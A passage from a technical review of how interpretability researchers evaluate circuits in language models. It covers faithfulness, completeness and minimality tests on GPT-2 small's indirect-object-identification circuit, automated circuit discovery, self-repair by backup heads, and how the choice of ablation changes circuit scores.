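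Errors can also cancel across prompts, because the formula averages the logit differences before comparing them. If the network's logit difference is 3.5 on every prompt, and a circuit's is 6 on half of them and 1 on the other half, the circuit gets a perfect score although it is off by 2.5 on every prompt. Averaging the KL divergence between the network's and the circuit's outputs avoids this, because the divergence is never negative, but the average can still hide a few bad failures.

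Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for such failures. They paired each of 1,000 IOI prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and measured the circuit's KL divergence from the network (lower is better) on all million pairs. The mean was 5.15 and the worst case 14.64. They found that the circuit did worst on sentences in which somebody gives a kiss or a necklace, and suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The prompts in a pair could also name different objects and places, which makes the test harsher than the original one. The mean for the circuit behind GPT-2 small's year comparisons (the "greater-than" task) was only 2.09, so the IOI circuit's average already showed a poor match. The results also show that the quality of the match depends on details of the sentence unrelated to the task.

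### Completeness and the search for a damaging set

A circuit that contains only one of two identical mechanisms can be perfectly faithful. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes this in terms of logic gates, where the smallest set of edges with optimal faithfulness includes every edge of each AND gate but only one edge of each OR gate.

A circuit that includes only one of the two copies fails the completeness criterion. If *K* is the included copy, removing it stops the circuit from performing the task, while the network still performs it using the other copy.

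Wang and colleagues tested a naive circuit made up of the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. It had 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, and its faithfulness gap was only 0.1. By faithfulness alone, it was the better hypothesis. But when they removed random sets of heads, or a whole class such as the name movers, from both the network and the naive circuit, the network kept much more of its performance because it had backup heads that the naive circuit left out.

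The criterion covers every possible *K*, and 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested ten random sets, then each class of heads, and finally sets found by a greedy search. The greedy search started with an empty *K*, drew ten heads at random from the rest of the circuit, added the one that widened the gap most, and repeated.

Their full circuit did well in the first two searches, with only small gaps, but the greedy search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference (unrelated to the 87% faithfulness result). The naive circuit had similarly large gaps in the greedy search. The damaging sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain what the circuit was missing. The circuit is therefore incomplete by their own definition, and the evidence supports only the weaker claim that it is more complete than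 the naive one when researchers remove random sets or whole classes.

The random search was unlikely to find this. Suppose a gap appears only when five particular heads are all missing. A random set has a 1/32 chance of containing all five, so ten sets have about a 27% chance of including at least one that does. The true chance is lower, because a random set usually also contains heads whose loss disables both the circuit and the network, which removes the gap.

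Miller and colleagues point out that the entire network is trivially optimal on both faithfulness and completeness, so neither criterion excludes it as a circuit.

### Minimality and the freedom to choose *K*

Minimality is meant to exclude unnecessary components from a circuit. A head that does nothing on IOI prompts scores zero for every *K*, because removing it makes no difference whatever else is missing.

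The definition includes the set *K* because a head may seem unnecessary while its backup is still present. For most heads, Wang and colleagues used the other members of the same class as *K*, and for some they chose *K* more carefully. With *K* removed, removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

This criterion is easy to meet, because the researcher can search for a suitable *K* and needs only one. Two of the backup heads passed by lowering the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41 in a circuit that had already lost all its name movers and negative heads and could barely do the task. The false hypothesis that these heads contribute to IOI in the intact network would therefore pass too. Shi and colleagues later replaced the 1% threshold with a statistical test.

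The score also doesn't depend on the direction of the change. The third name mover passed the minimality test when *K* was the other two, but removing it *raised* the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. Backup heads may have overcompensated. The head still counted as necessary because of an effect opposite to the one its label implies, so a good minimality score is not evidence that a head plays the role assigned to it.

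### From test to search target

Finding the IOI circuit took a great deal of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for edges with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full network and goes through the edges from the output back towards the input. At each edge it makes the same decision:

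1. Replace the edge's activation with its value on a corrupted prompt.
2. Measure how much this increases the KL divergence from the full network, averaged over the prompts.
3. If the increase is below a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise keep it.

GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of them, all of which researchers had already identified by hand.

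ACDC needs at least one run of the network for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effects of all edges from two forward passes and one backward pass. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), gives each edge *e* the score

|(*e* corrupted − *e* clean) · ∂*L*/∂*e*|

The gradient ∂*L*/∂*e* is the rate at which the measure *L*, such as the logit difference, changes when the edge's activation changes slightly. EAP multiplies this gradient by the actual change in activation, assuming the response is linear, and keeps the *k* edges with the highest scores. These scores estimate the effects of patching, but they correlated only weakly with the measured effects (*R*² = 0.27) on a task in which a small model completes Python documentation.

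ACDC and EAP handle redundancy differently. If two edges feed an OR gate, ACDC removes the first because the output doesn't change, then keeps the second because the output now depends on it. The resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete, since it contains only one copy of the mechanism. EAP scores each edge with the other still in place, so it may give both a score near zero and drop them both. ACDC can also miss components that lower the logit of the correct answer. Conmy and colleagues found that it missed the negative name movers when it optimised the logit difference, and recovered them with KL divergence only at very small thresholds.

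Both papers judged the methods largely by how well they recovered circuits that people had found by hand. Conmy and colleagues admit that such circuits probably contain superfluous edges and lack important ones. Overlap with a manual circuit is also a poor guide to performance. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the components in the manual IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%.

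Automated search can also make a faithfulness score weaker evidence. Suppose a researcher runs a search until it finds a small circuit that recovers 90% of the network's performance on 100 prompts, then reports that score for the same prompts. The score could not have been lower, so it fails Mayo and Spanos's second condition completely. The search could have failed, because a small circuit with that score might not exist. Its success is evidence that one does exist, but only weak evidence that the network normally computes the answer that way.

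Scoring the circuit on new prompts restores part of the test. Conmy and colleagues did this for one of their tasks, in which the model continues a repeated sequence. A circuit that fits only the peculiarities of the search prompts will probably do badly on new ones. But if the researcher reuses the same prompt templates, ablation and measure, any weakness in those choices affects both the search and the test.

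In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used separate prompts for discovery, validation and testing. They compared pairs of equally large circuits from four discovery methods, on IOI and three other tasks, and measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the intact network on the test prompts. Even with separate prompts, the circuit with better KL faithfulness on the validation prompts agreed with the network less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. When they instead made random changes to published circuits, the rate was 4.4% to 7.8%. This difference would be expected if searches tend to select circuits that score well because of flaws in the metric, though the discovered circuits may simply be closer in quality and harder to rank. The agreement measure also isn't fully independent of KL faithfulness, since both involve ablating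 the complement.

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trains an agent to prune edges from GPT-2 small and explicitly rewards it for faithfulness. He warns that a circuit could score highly as an artefact of the reward, so he adds three checks. Removing the circuit should destroy the behaviour, a random circuit of the same size should be unfaithful, and the circuit should contain the components that earlier researchers identified. On seven behaviours that the agent had not trained on, faithfulness was close to zero in the first two checks, and the circuits contained most or all of the components that earlier work had identified, where there were any. The first two checks use the same faithfulness score as the reward. The third does not depend on that score, but a circuit with several hundred edges can involve a large share of the model's 156 heads and MLP blocks. The presence of seven particular components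 therefore means little unless we know how many of them a random circuit of that size would contain.

### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) changed both the units of a circuit and the way to score it. Because a single head or neuron often serves several unrelated purposes, they used sparse autoencoders. These are separately trained networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned set, plus an error term for whatever the sum misses. A feature might respond to plural nouns. Each feature and error term is a component of the circuit, and the researchers selected the important ones with a refined version of attribution patching.

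Their main task was subject-verb agreement, where "The boy near the teacher" calls for "has" and "The boys near the teacher" for "have". Writing *m* for the average score on the task and ∅ for the empty circuit, with every component mean-ablated, they define

faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*M*) − *m*(∅))

The ideal score is 1. Subtracting *m*(∅) keeps a circuit from getting credit for what the averages alone achieve. To measure completeness, they apply the same formula to the complement, *M* \ *C*, where the ideal score is 0.

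Marks and colleagues scored the circuits on sentences that they had not used for discovery. They left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation because early components tend to process particular words, and the new sentences contained different ones. About 100 components accounted for most of the performance of Pythia-70M, a small language model, whereas a circuit of neurons needed around 1,500 to account for half. The comparison somewhat favours the features, since an error term can carry far more information than a neuron, and removing the error terms from the residual stream severely damaged performance. The circuit they interpreted in detail was much less faithful. To keep the labelling manageable, they chose one with 86 components and a faithfulness of 0.21, so their description of the mechanism covers about a fifth of the model's performance.

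Their completeness score is easier to compute than Wang and colleagues' because it uses a single choice of *K*, the whole circuit, and so needs no search. With *K* = *C*, the original formula compares the empty circuit with *M* \ *C*, and the difference between these is the numerator of the new score. The score detects a second mechanism that is entirely separate from the circuit, but a low value doesn't show that the circuit includes everything relevant, because the circuit and its complement may both be unable to do the task alone. *Query Circuits* (2025), which treats scoring the complement as standard practice, found that complements scored uniformly low even for discovery methods whose circuits were less faithful.

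A circuit can be incomplete even if it is faithful and its complement fails the task. This can happen when two redundant parts depend on the same earlier component. The naive IOI circuit would probably pass both tests. Its complement contains the backup name movers but not the S-inhibition heads, which the backups presumably also need to pick out "Mary". The omission of the backups shows up only if the researcher removes the name movers and leaves the S-inhibition heads in place.

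## Backup components and self-repair after ablation

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers while checking whether they had missed anything. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

They then searched again for heads that directly influence the logits, with the name movers ablated, and labelled the eight strongest backup name movers. On ordinary IOI prompts, four of these heads behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly copies the first "John", and one seems to track the subject of each clause.

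Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the name mover knockout and found that the logit difference fell 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. The backup heads' direct contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68 after the knockout. Ablating the backup heads and name movers together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Researchers call this compensation "self-repair". Several of the mechanisms behind it look like side effects of how the network normally works, although the name suggests a purpose.

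### Direct effect and total effect

A component's direct effect is what the component itself adds to the logits, with every other component held at its normal value. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which also includes the changes in all later components as they recompute their outputs from the altered input.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can split the logit difference into contributions from individual components. In this invented example, she ablates a name mover head in a circuit that also has one backup head and one head that lowers the logit difference.

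| Contribution to the logit difference | Intact network | Name mover ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Backup head | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Suppressing head | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Everything else | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The name mover's direct effect is 2.0, but ablating it lowers the logit difference by only 0.5. Self-repair makes up the other 1.5, because the backup head contributes 0.9 more and the suppressing head subtracts 0.6 less. The name mover's direct effect is 57% of the original logit difference, and its total effect is 14%. The direct effect measures what the head writes, while the total effect measures what the network would lose without it.

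### Self-repair in other models

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied the language model Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They resample-ablated one whole attention layer at a time, using activations from 15 other prompts, and measured how each later layer's direct effect on the model's top answer changed. Compensation was strongest when they ablated middle layers, with later layers restoring about 70% of the lost logit.

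Part of the compensation came from a later attention layer, which contributed more than before the ablation. The rest came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the top answer but lowered it less after the ablation. When the ablated layer was nearer the end of the network, the MLP blocks accounted for almost all of the compensation.

Self-repair doesn't require dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages redundancy. Chinchilla 7B shows self-repair even though its developers trained it without dropout. Wang and colleagues had guessed that backup heads result from dropout, and dropout may still have contributed to self-repair in GPT-2 small.

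Ablating a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) instead resample-ablated single heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models on general text like that used in training. They examined each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. For many heads in the later layers, components after the ablated head partly compensated for its loss, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes these components overcompensated, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

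### Rescaling and released suppression

Some of this repair comes from the final layer normalisation rather than from other heads or neurons. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the transformer divides by a smaller number and the remaining components have a larger effect on the logits.

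Suppose the right answer has a logit of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head scales up the rest by 2%. The new logit is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79, so the loss is 0.21 rather than 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they had to cap extreme values and treat the figure as a rough indication. Rescaling matters less when the measure is a logit difference, because the 2% then applies to a much smaller number. If the difference were 3.5 and the head supplied 0.5 of it, the loss would be 0.44 instead of 0.5.

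Heads that normally suppress the answer also contribute to self-repair. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small across ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, it suppresses "love", which makes "war" more likely. On IOI prompts the name movers predict "Mary", so the head suppresses "Mary". When the name movers are ablated, the head has less to suppress, which offsets part of the loss. The two negative heads, which work differently from the backup heads, accounted for 39% of the self-repair that followed the name-mover knockout.

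Rushing and Nanda found the same pattern in individual neurons. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last MLP block often made up for a tenth of the ablated head's direct effect. They also checked a smaller model, where different neurons did this on different prompts, so a researcher can't account for the repair by adding a fixed list of neurons to the circuit.

### Does anything switch on?

The word "backup" suggests a component that is idle until another one fails. Deleting a component can't test this, because it compares only two states. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) therefore weakened a signal in steps. They had Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons from their normal value (a dose λ of 1) through a neutral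 midpoint (0) to their value on the opposite statement (−1), and at each step measured the contribution *E* of later parts of the network.

A part that switched on would keep a constant contribution and then jump. Instead, 68 of the 81 parts they tested roughly followed a straight line,

*E*(λ) = *b* + γλ

where *b* and γ are constants for each part, except that *b* can differ between true and false statements. For 52 of them γ was negative, so their support for the right verdict grew steadily as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that ablation recruits nothing new and only reveals a relationship that was already at work. In their account, zero, mean and resample ablation are different doses of the same intervention, and the prompts determine the dose. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the repair they checked, perhaps because swapping a signal for its opposite need not shrink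 the residual stream.

The straight lines predicted the results at two doses that the researchers had left out of the fit, but those doses lay between the fitted ones, so other smooth curves might have predicted them equally well. The study also covers only one task, and the researchers chose the parts because their weights linked them to words such as "true" and "false". They found the same pattern in seven of the ten IOI heads they could test, all with negative γ. A head with negative γ could have favoured "Mary" all along, rather than opposing that answer at first, and favoured it more as the name movers weakened. This would fit the 0.57 that Gong and colleagues measured for the backup heads in the intact network.

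Gong and colleagues also found that the backups contributed more with each name mover removed. This response was specific to the name movers. Their method ranks heads by how much more important they become when others are missing. Removing the name movers put the known backups near the top of this ranking. Removing other groups of three heads, which did similar damage, left the backups ranked no better than chance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for an image model, where compensation depended on what the removed block computed rather than on the size of the disturbance.

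Nobody has established why networks develop self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that fine-tuning on IOI increased the self-repair of one name mover. Rushing and Nanda speculate that many layers refine the current guess, so a later head does a job if no earlier head has done it. In support, they note that the backup name movers also copy names on ordinary text when nothing has been ablated.

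### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation have long worked on cases with the same structure. Suppose two people throw stones at a bottle, and either stone would break it on its own. If both stones hit at once, the breaking is overdetermined. If one stone breaks the bottle before the other arrives, the first throw has preempted the second. In both cases, at least one throw helped break the bottle even though the bottle would have broken without it.

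A simple counterfactual account says that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. This account gives the wrong answer when another cause would have been enough to produce the same effect, and Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that even sophisticated versions still have trouble with such examples. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that interpretability research has the same problem. Ablation and patching both test for counterfactual dependence, so they can miss causes in these cases.

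A model may therefore have been using a component even if the behaviour survives that component's removal. For example, the false hypothesis that the name movers play no part in IOI predicts that ablating them will make little difference. The 5% drop is roughly consistent with this prediction, so the test fails to rule out the hypothesis. A large drop is better evidence of influence, because self-repair tends to hide an effect rather than create one.

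The knockout is closer to preemption than to overdetermination, since the backups contributed much less while the name movers were working. They did contribute something, so it isn't a pure case of preemption. If two mechanisms both produce the answer, a circuit meant to describe the intact network should include both, but a fully preempted backup belongs only in a separate hypothesis about what the network would do if damaged.

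Suppression fits neither pattern. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a toy network in which one component adds *x* to the output and a later one adds −*x*. Ablating the first component leaves the output unchanged, because its contribution and the cancellation disappear together. The example illustrates Mueller's other point, that counterfactual dependence is often not transitive in neural networks. The later component depends on the first, and the output depends on the later component, but the output doesn't depend on the first.

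### What the remedies cost

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair does limited harm to circuit discovery, because a researcher only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, few components matter much, and repair is usually incomplete. This is reasonable for typical heads, but repair can be almost complete on a narrow task, as it was for the name movers.

Self-repair still occurs under resample ablation, which the Chinchilla and Pythia experiments both used. Resample ablation may reduce the rescaling from normalisation, however. For one late head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head mattered most, zero ablation shrank the residual stream every time, mean ablation 99% of the time and resample ablation 91% of the time. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factor at its original value. When Gong and colleagues held the factor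 fixed, the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance, so doing this removes only a small part of the repair in IOI.

**Measuring direct effects** is the remedy that needs the least compute, because one run of the intact network gives every component's direct effect on the output for a prompt. This reveals the name movers, but it misses components that work through others, such as the S-inhibition heads. It also counts a component's contribution in full even when later layers partly cancel it.

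**Joint ablation** removes a component together with its possible replacements. Finding the right group is difficult because there are so many combinations of heads. Gong and colleagues avoid this search by starting from a known group, the name movers. They ablate each remaining head twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows when the name movers are removed. For 141 heads, this takes 284 runs per batch of prompts. A known backup outranked another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network.

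That comparison favours their method somewhat, because Wang and colleagues had also identified the backups by removing the name movers. The method needs a researcher to supply the first group. The heads it selected completed circuits better than random heads in all eight other models, but better than the next-strongest heads of the same type in only five.

Damage from a joint ablation is also hard to interpret, because the effects of groups don't simply add up. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating every head on IOI does less damage than ablating the circuit alone, the same anomaly that Shi and colleagues found.

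**Restoring activations** can mean holding either the backup heads or every later component at their values from the intact network while ablating the name movers. Holding the backup heads fixed prevents them from compensating. When Gong and colleagues did this, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which is direct evidence that the backups do some of the repair. This takes little extra work if the researcher already knows which heads to hold fixed. Holding every later component fixed leaves only the direct effect. The intervention also combines activations that never occur together in normal operation.

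She can instead restore a single clean activation in a corrupted run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show how this relates to corrupting a clean run:

effect of corrupting = effect of restoring + interaction

The interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. It is negative for the backup name movers, so corrupting them one at a time makes them look less important. Restoring takes no more runs than corrupting, but it assigns almost no importance to the duplicate token and previous token heads, which matter only when other heads are also active. When the corrupted prompts contained three unrelated names, the head rankings from restoring and corrupting had a correlation of 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

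## When zero, mean and resample ablation disagree about a circuit

Wang and colleagues found that their IOI circuit recovers 87% of the logit difference, but that figure depends on how they ablated the rest of the model. When Miller and colleagues rescored the same circuit with other reasonable procedures, some gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

### Six choices behind one score

Miller and colleagues describe an ablation experiment by six choices:

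1. the granularity, meaning whether the smallest parts are layers, heads, neurons or learned features
2. whether to replace whole outputs (nodes), edges or paths
3. the replacement value
4. whether to replace activations at every token position, or only at those that the hypothesis leaves out
5. whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
6. whether to replace the circuit or its complement

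In a review of seven earlier studies, no two had made the same six methodological choices. Scores of 87% in one study and 90% in another may therefore measure different things.

For the IOI circuit, they varied the ablation, the prompts and the way of calculating the score.

| Change | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Replace edges instead of whole outputs | Higher |
| Resample instead of averaging | Lower |
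| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Use sentences where the repeated name comes first | Higher |
| Average over more prompts | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions but tested it by replacing whole outputs. The test that best matches their hypothesis, which replaces edges at specific positions, gave a median score well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full network does. Either the circuit omits something that normally suppresses the right name, or the replacement values themselves raise the score.

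Testing individual edges rather than whole components can also lower a circuit's score. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models. Keeping every outgoing edge of the selected components, instead of only the selected edges, raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

The size of the averaging set matters because an average over a few prompts still contains some of their individual details. With a single prompt, mean ablation is the same as resample ablation. Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven prompts per sentence template, so the random part of their average was still about 1/√7, or 38%, as large as in a single prompt. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, and scores rose steadily as the averaging set grew, so both results may have the same cause. (The difference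 between resampling and averaging was statistically significant for whole outputs but not for edges.)

The order of averaging can change the score a lot. Suppose the network's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. If we average the logit differences first, both come to 2.25, so the circuit recovers 100%. If we compute the percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%. Prompts on which the network barely prefers either name can produce enormous percentages, which may explain why Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Even the scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. They conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

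Resampling doesn't always give the lower score. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored circuits for IOI and the Python docstring task, scaling the scores so that an empty circuit gets 0 and the full network gets 1.

| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, found by hand | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| IOI, found by ACDC | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
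| IOI, found by Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |
| Docstring, found by hand | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| Docstring, found by ACDC (129 edges) | 0.729 | 0.918 | 1.006 |

Edge Pruning, a search method that learns which edges to keep, found an IOI circuit that scores close to the ideal value of 1 under resampling but nearly 1.5 under mean ablation. Four of the six automatically found circuits in the study scored closer to 1 under resampling than under mean ablation, while both manual circuits scored closer to 1 under mean ablation. Circuits may fit the ablation that researchers used to find or select them, since ACDC searches with resampled activations. But the researchers who found the docstring circuit by hand had also tested it with resampling, so that can't be the whole explanation.

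### A model with two correct circuits

It is hard to tell which of these scores is right when the true circuit is unknown. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. Because the weights come from the program rather than from training, we know how the model works.

One such model, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the share of characters so far that are "x". Given y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 2/5. An MLP block marks each "x" with a 1 and every other character with a 0, and an attention head averages the marks up to the current position. The head also needs position information, which it receives through a direct edge from the input.

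Suppose a researcher resamples that edge, using the prompt z, w, w, y, x. The characters are different, but the head receives the same position information, so the output doesn't change and the test implies that the edge is not part of the circuit. If she sets the edge to zero instead, the head loses the information it needs to select which marks to average. The output is then wrong, which implies that the edge is part of the circuit. Mean ablation could give either result, depending on whether the average is taken separately at each position, which preserves the position information, or pooled over all positions, which destroys it.

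Conmy and colleagues had tested ACDC and two other discovery methods on this model. All three methods used or approximated resampling, but Conmy and colleagues judged the results against the set of edges needed under *zero* ablation, which none fully recovered. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score edges, then judged the results of all three against the edges needed under resampling. All three recovered the circuit perfectly, both in X-Proportion and in a second Tracr model that reverses a sequence.

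The methods appeared to fail because the researchers used one definition of the task to find the circuit and another to grade it. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is defined only once the researcher has chosen an ablation and a measure. In X-Proportion, the researcher has to decide whether working out the positions is part of the task. In IOI, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for a circuit that includes the mechanism for recognising that a name comes next, and mean ablation for a circuit that leaves this mechanism out. Their recommendation to use zero ablation is less convincing for a trained network, where zeros can also break later layers for reasons unrelated to the missing information.

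Resampling can also introduce false signals, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Miller and colleagues rescored a circuit that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean-ablating the entire model gave about 33% accuracy, the rate for guessing among three sports. When they resampled from a prompt about an athlete in another sport, both the fully ablated model and the circuit scored 0%, because the replacement activations pointed to the wrong sport. The original researchers only wanted to find where recall happens, so this result doesn't refute their work.

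*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs networks in which patching any single component reverses the decision but ablating any single one does not. Its ablations edit the network's weights, but a simpler example using addition shows how the two tests can disagree. Suppose two components each contribute +2 on one prompt and −3 on the opposite prompt, and the network answers "yes" if the total is positive. On the first prompt, deleting one component leaves +2, so the answer is still "yes". Patching one from the opposite prompt gives 2 − 3 = −1, so the answer becomes "no". The other component contributes +2 before and after the deletion, so the unchanged answer does not come from self-repair, though the ablation result alone might suggest it.

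### Ranking circuits of equal size

In these examples, each ablation gives a correct answer to some question, but Geng and colleagues argue that an ablation can also lead a researcher to choose the worse of two circuits.

Geng and colleagues used fourteen tasks. For four of them (IOI, greater-than, docstrings and acronyms), researchers had already found circuits by hand in language models. The other ten come from *InterpBench* (2024), a collection of 85 small transformers trained to contain the circuits of Tracr programs, plus one with a simplified IOI circuit. Each of these networks contains a known circuit, but its weights come from training rather than direct compilation. Geng and colleagues chose the ten largest circuits that they could convert exactly into their edge format.

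For each task, they took the known or published circuit as a reference and randomly swapped some of its components for an equal number from outside it. The swaps ranged from one component to 75% of the reference. They then gave each circuit *S* two scores, both higher for better circuits.

- *F*(*S*) is the negative KL divergence from the full network on 100 validation prompts, under whichever ablation is being tested.
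- *Q*(*S*) is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full network on 100 other prompts, always under resampling. (For greater-than, it is how often the circuit names a valid year.)

A pair of circuits, *A* and *B*, is *misranked* if *Q*(*A*) > *Q*(*B*) but *F*(*B*) > *F*(*A*). A researcher who relied on faithfulness would choose *B*, although *A* reproduces the network's behaviour better as measured by *Q*. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs.

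| Pairs compared | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, two edited circuits | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| IOI, two edited circuits | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| IOI, reference and an edited circuit | 4.4 | 33.9 | 3.9 |
| Four hand-studied tasks, outputs of discovery methods | 18.0 | 27.6 | 41.2 |

KL faithfulness under zero ablation was no better than a coin toss at ranking pairs of greater-than circuits. The mistakes were also large, lowering *Q* by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

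For the IOI reference, mean ablation looks much worse than zero ablation when circuits are scored by KL divergence. But when Geng and colleagues scored the same circuits by logit difference, mean ablation misranked 9 of 180 pairs (5%) and zero ablation misranked 142 (79%). The table is therefore no reason to prefer zero ablation for IOI.

When resample ablation misranked pairs of circuits found by discovery methods, as it did for the 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs mentioned earlier, the loss was usually small. The median was 0.67 percentage points, or two answers in 300, given 100 test prompts with three replacement prompts each. Some of the smallest differences probably come from the choice of test prompts. The loss was five points or more in only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs, compared with 506 of 2,192 under zero ablation.

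Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to *context distortion*. A circuit's components still receive input from outside the circuit, and ablation changes that input. A circuit that is less disrupted by the replacement values can therefore score higher than one that matches the intact network more closely.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs that differed by at least half a point of *Q* and stayed misranked on both sets of prompts. They restored the intact network's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits, trying up to 50 random selections per pair. For 96 of the pairs, at least one selection reversed the ranking on both sets. Sixty pairs needed only about 5% of the eligible groups of connections, typically 17 connections into a single component.

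The experiment lacks a baseline for how often random restorations reverse a ranking. If each one had a 6% chance of doing so on both sets, at least one of 50 independent tries would succeed 95% of the time. The actual tries were not independent, because later selections often came from within earlier successful ones, but 96 out of 100 is still hard to interpret without a baseline. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would provide one by showing how often it makes a correct ranking wrong. The experiment does show that rankings depend on signals from outside the circuit, sometimes on very few of them. It is weaker evidence that distortion of those signals caused the original mistakes.

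### Does the standard favour resampling?

Geng and colleagues use resampling to compute *Q*, their measure of which circuit is better, and this gives resampling an advantage in the comparison. A circuit that works well with resampled inputs but fails with zeros has a high *Q*, a high *F* under resampling and a low *F* under zero ablation, so the study counts the low score as an error. If the researchers had measured *Q* with zeros, the same circuit would have counted as bad. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% shows that the two ablations rank greater-than circuits very differently, but it can't show which ranking is right.

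*Q* does measure something real, since its average for greater-than fell from 99.3% after one swap to 53.7% after the researchers had replaced three quarters of the reference. The known circuits in *InterpBench* scored between 97.3% and 100%. If these circuits are correct, choosing an edited version over one of them is a mistake regardless of *Q*. In one *InterpBench* task, zero ablation led to that mistake in 129 of 180 comparisons.

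*InterpBench* also favours resample ablation, because its networks are trained by swapping activations between prompts. Training penalises a network if a swap inside the intended circuit doesn't have the effect expected from the program, or if a swap outside it changes the output. The networks are therefore trained to handle resampled activations but not zeros. Tracr models avoid this bias, but X-Proportion shows that even with them the researcher has to choose which circuit counts as correct.

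*Q* has other weaknesses. The docstring reference agrees with the full model on only 34% of test prompts, so a "better" docstring circuit may still be poor. For IOI, reproducing the network's mistakes raises *Q*, but GPT-2 small errs on fewer than 1% of these prompts, so a sample of 100 contains about one mistake. A high *Q* is therefore almost no evidence that a circuit reproduces the network's errors. Zhang and colleagues tested errors separately and found that the manual IOI circuit reproduced only 15.2% of them under mean ablation and 40.6% under resampling.

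A fairer comparison would measure behaviour under zero, mean and resample ablation, then check each method's faithfulness ranking against all three sets of results. If resampling still misranked fewer pairs when behaviour was measured under zero ablation, its advantage would be real.

### Different questions, damage or a fragile circuit

Suppose a circuit scores 0.9 under resampling and 0.2 under zero ablation. There are at least three ways to read this.

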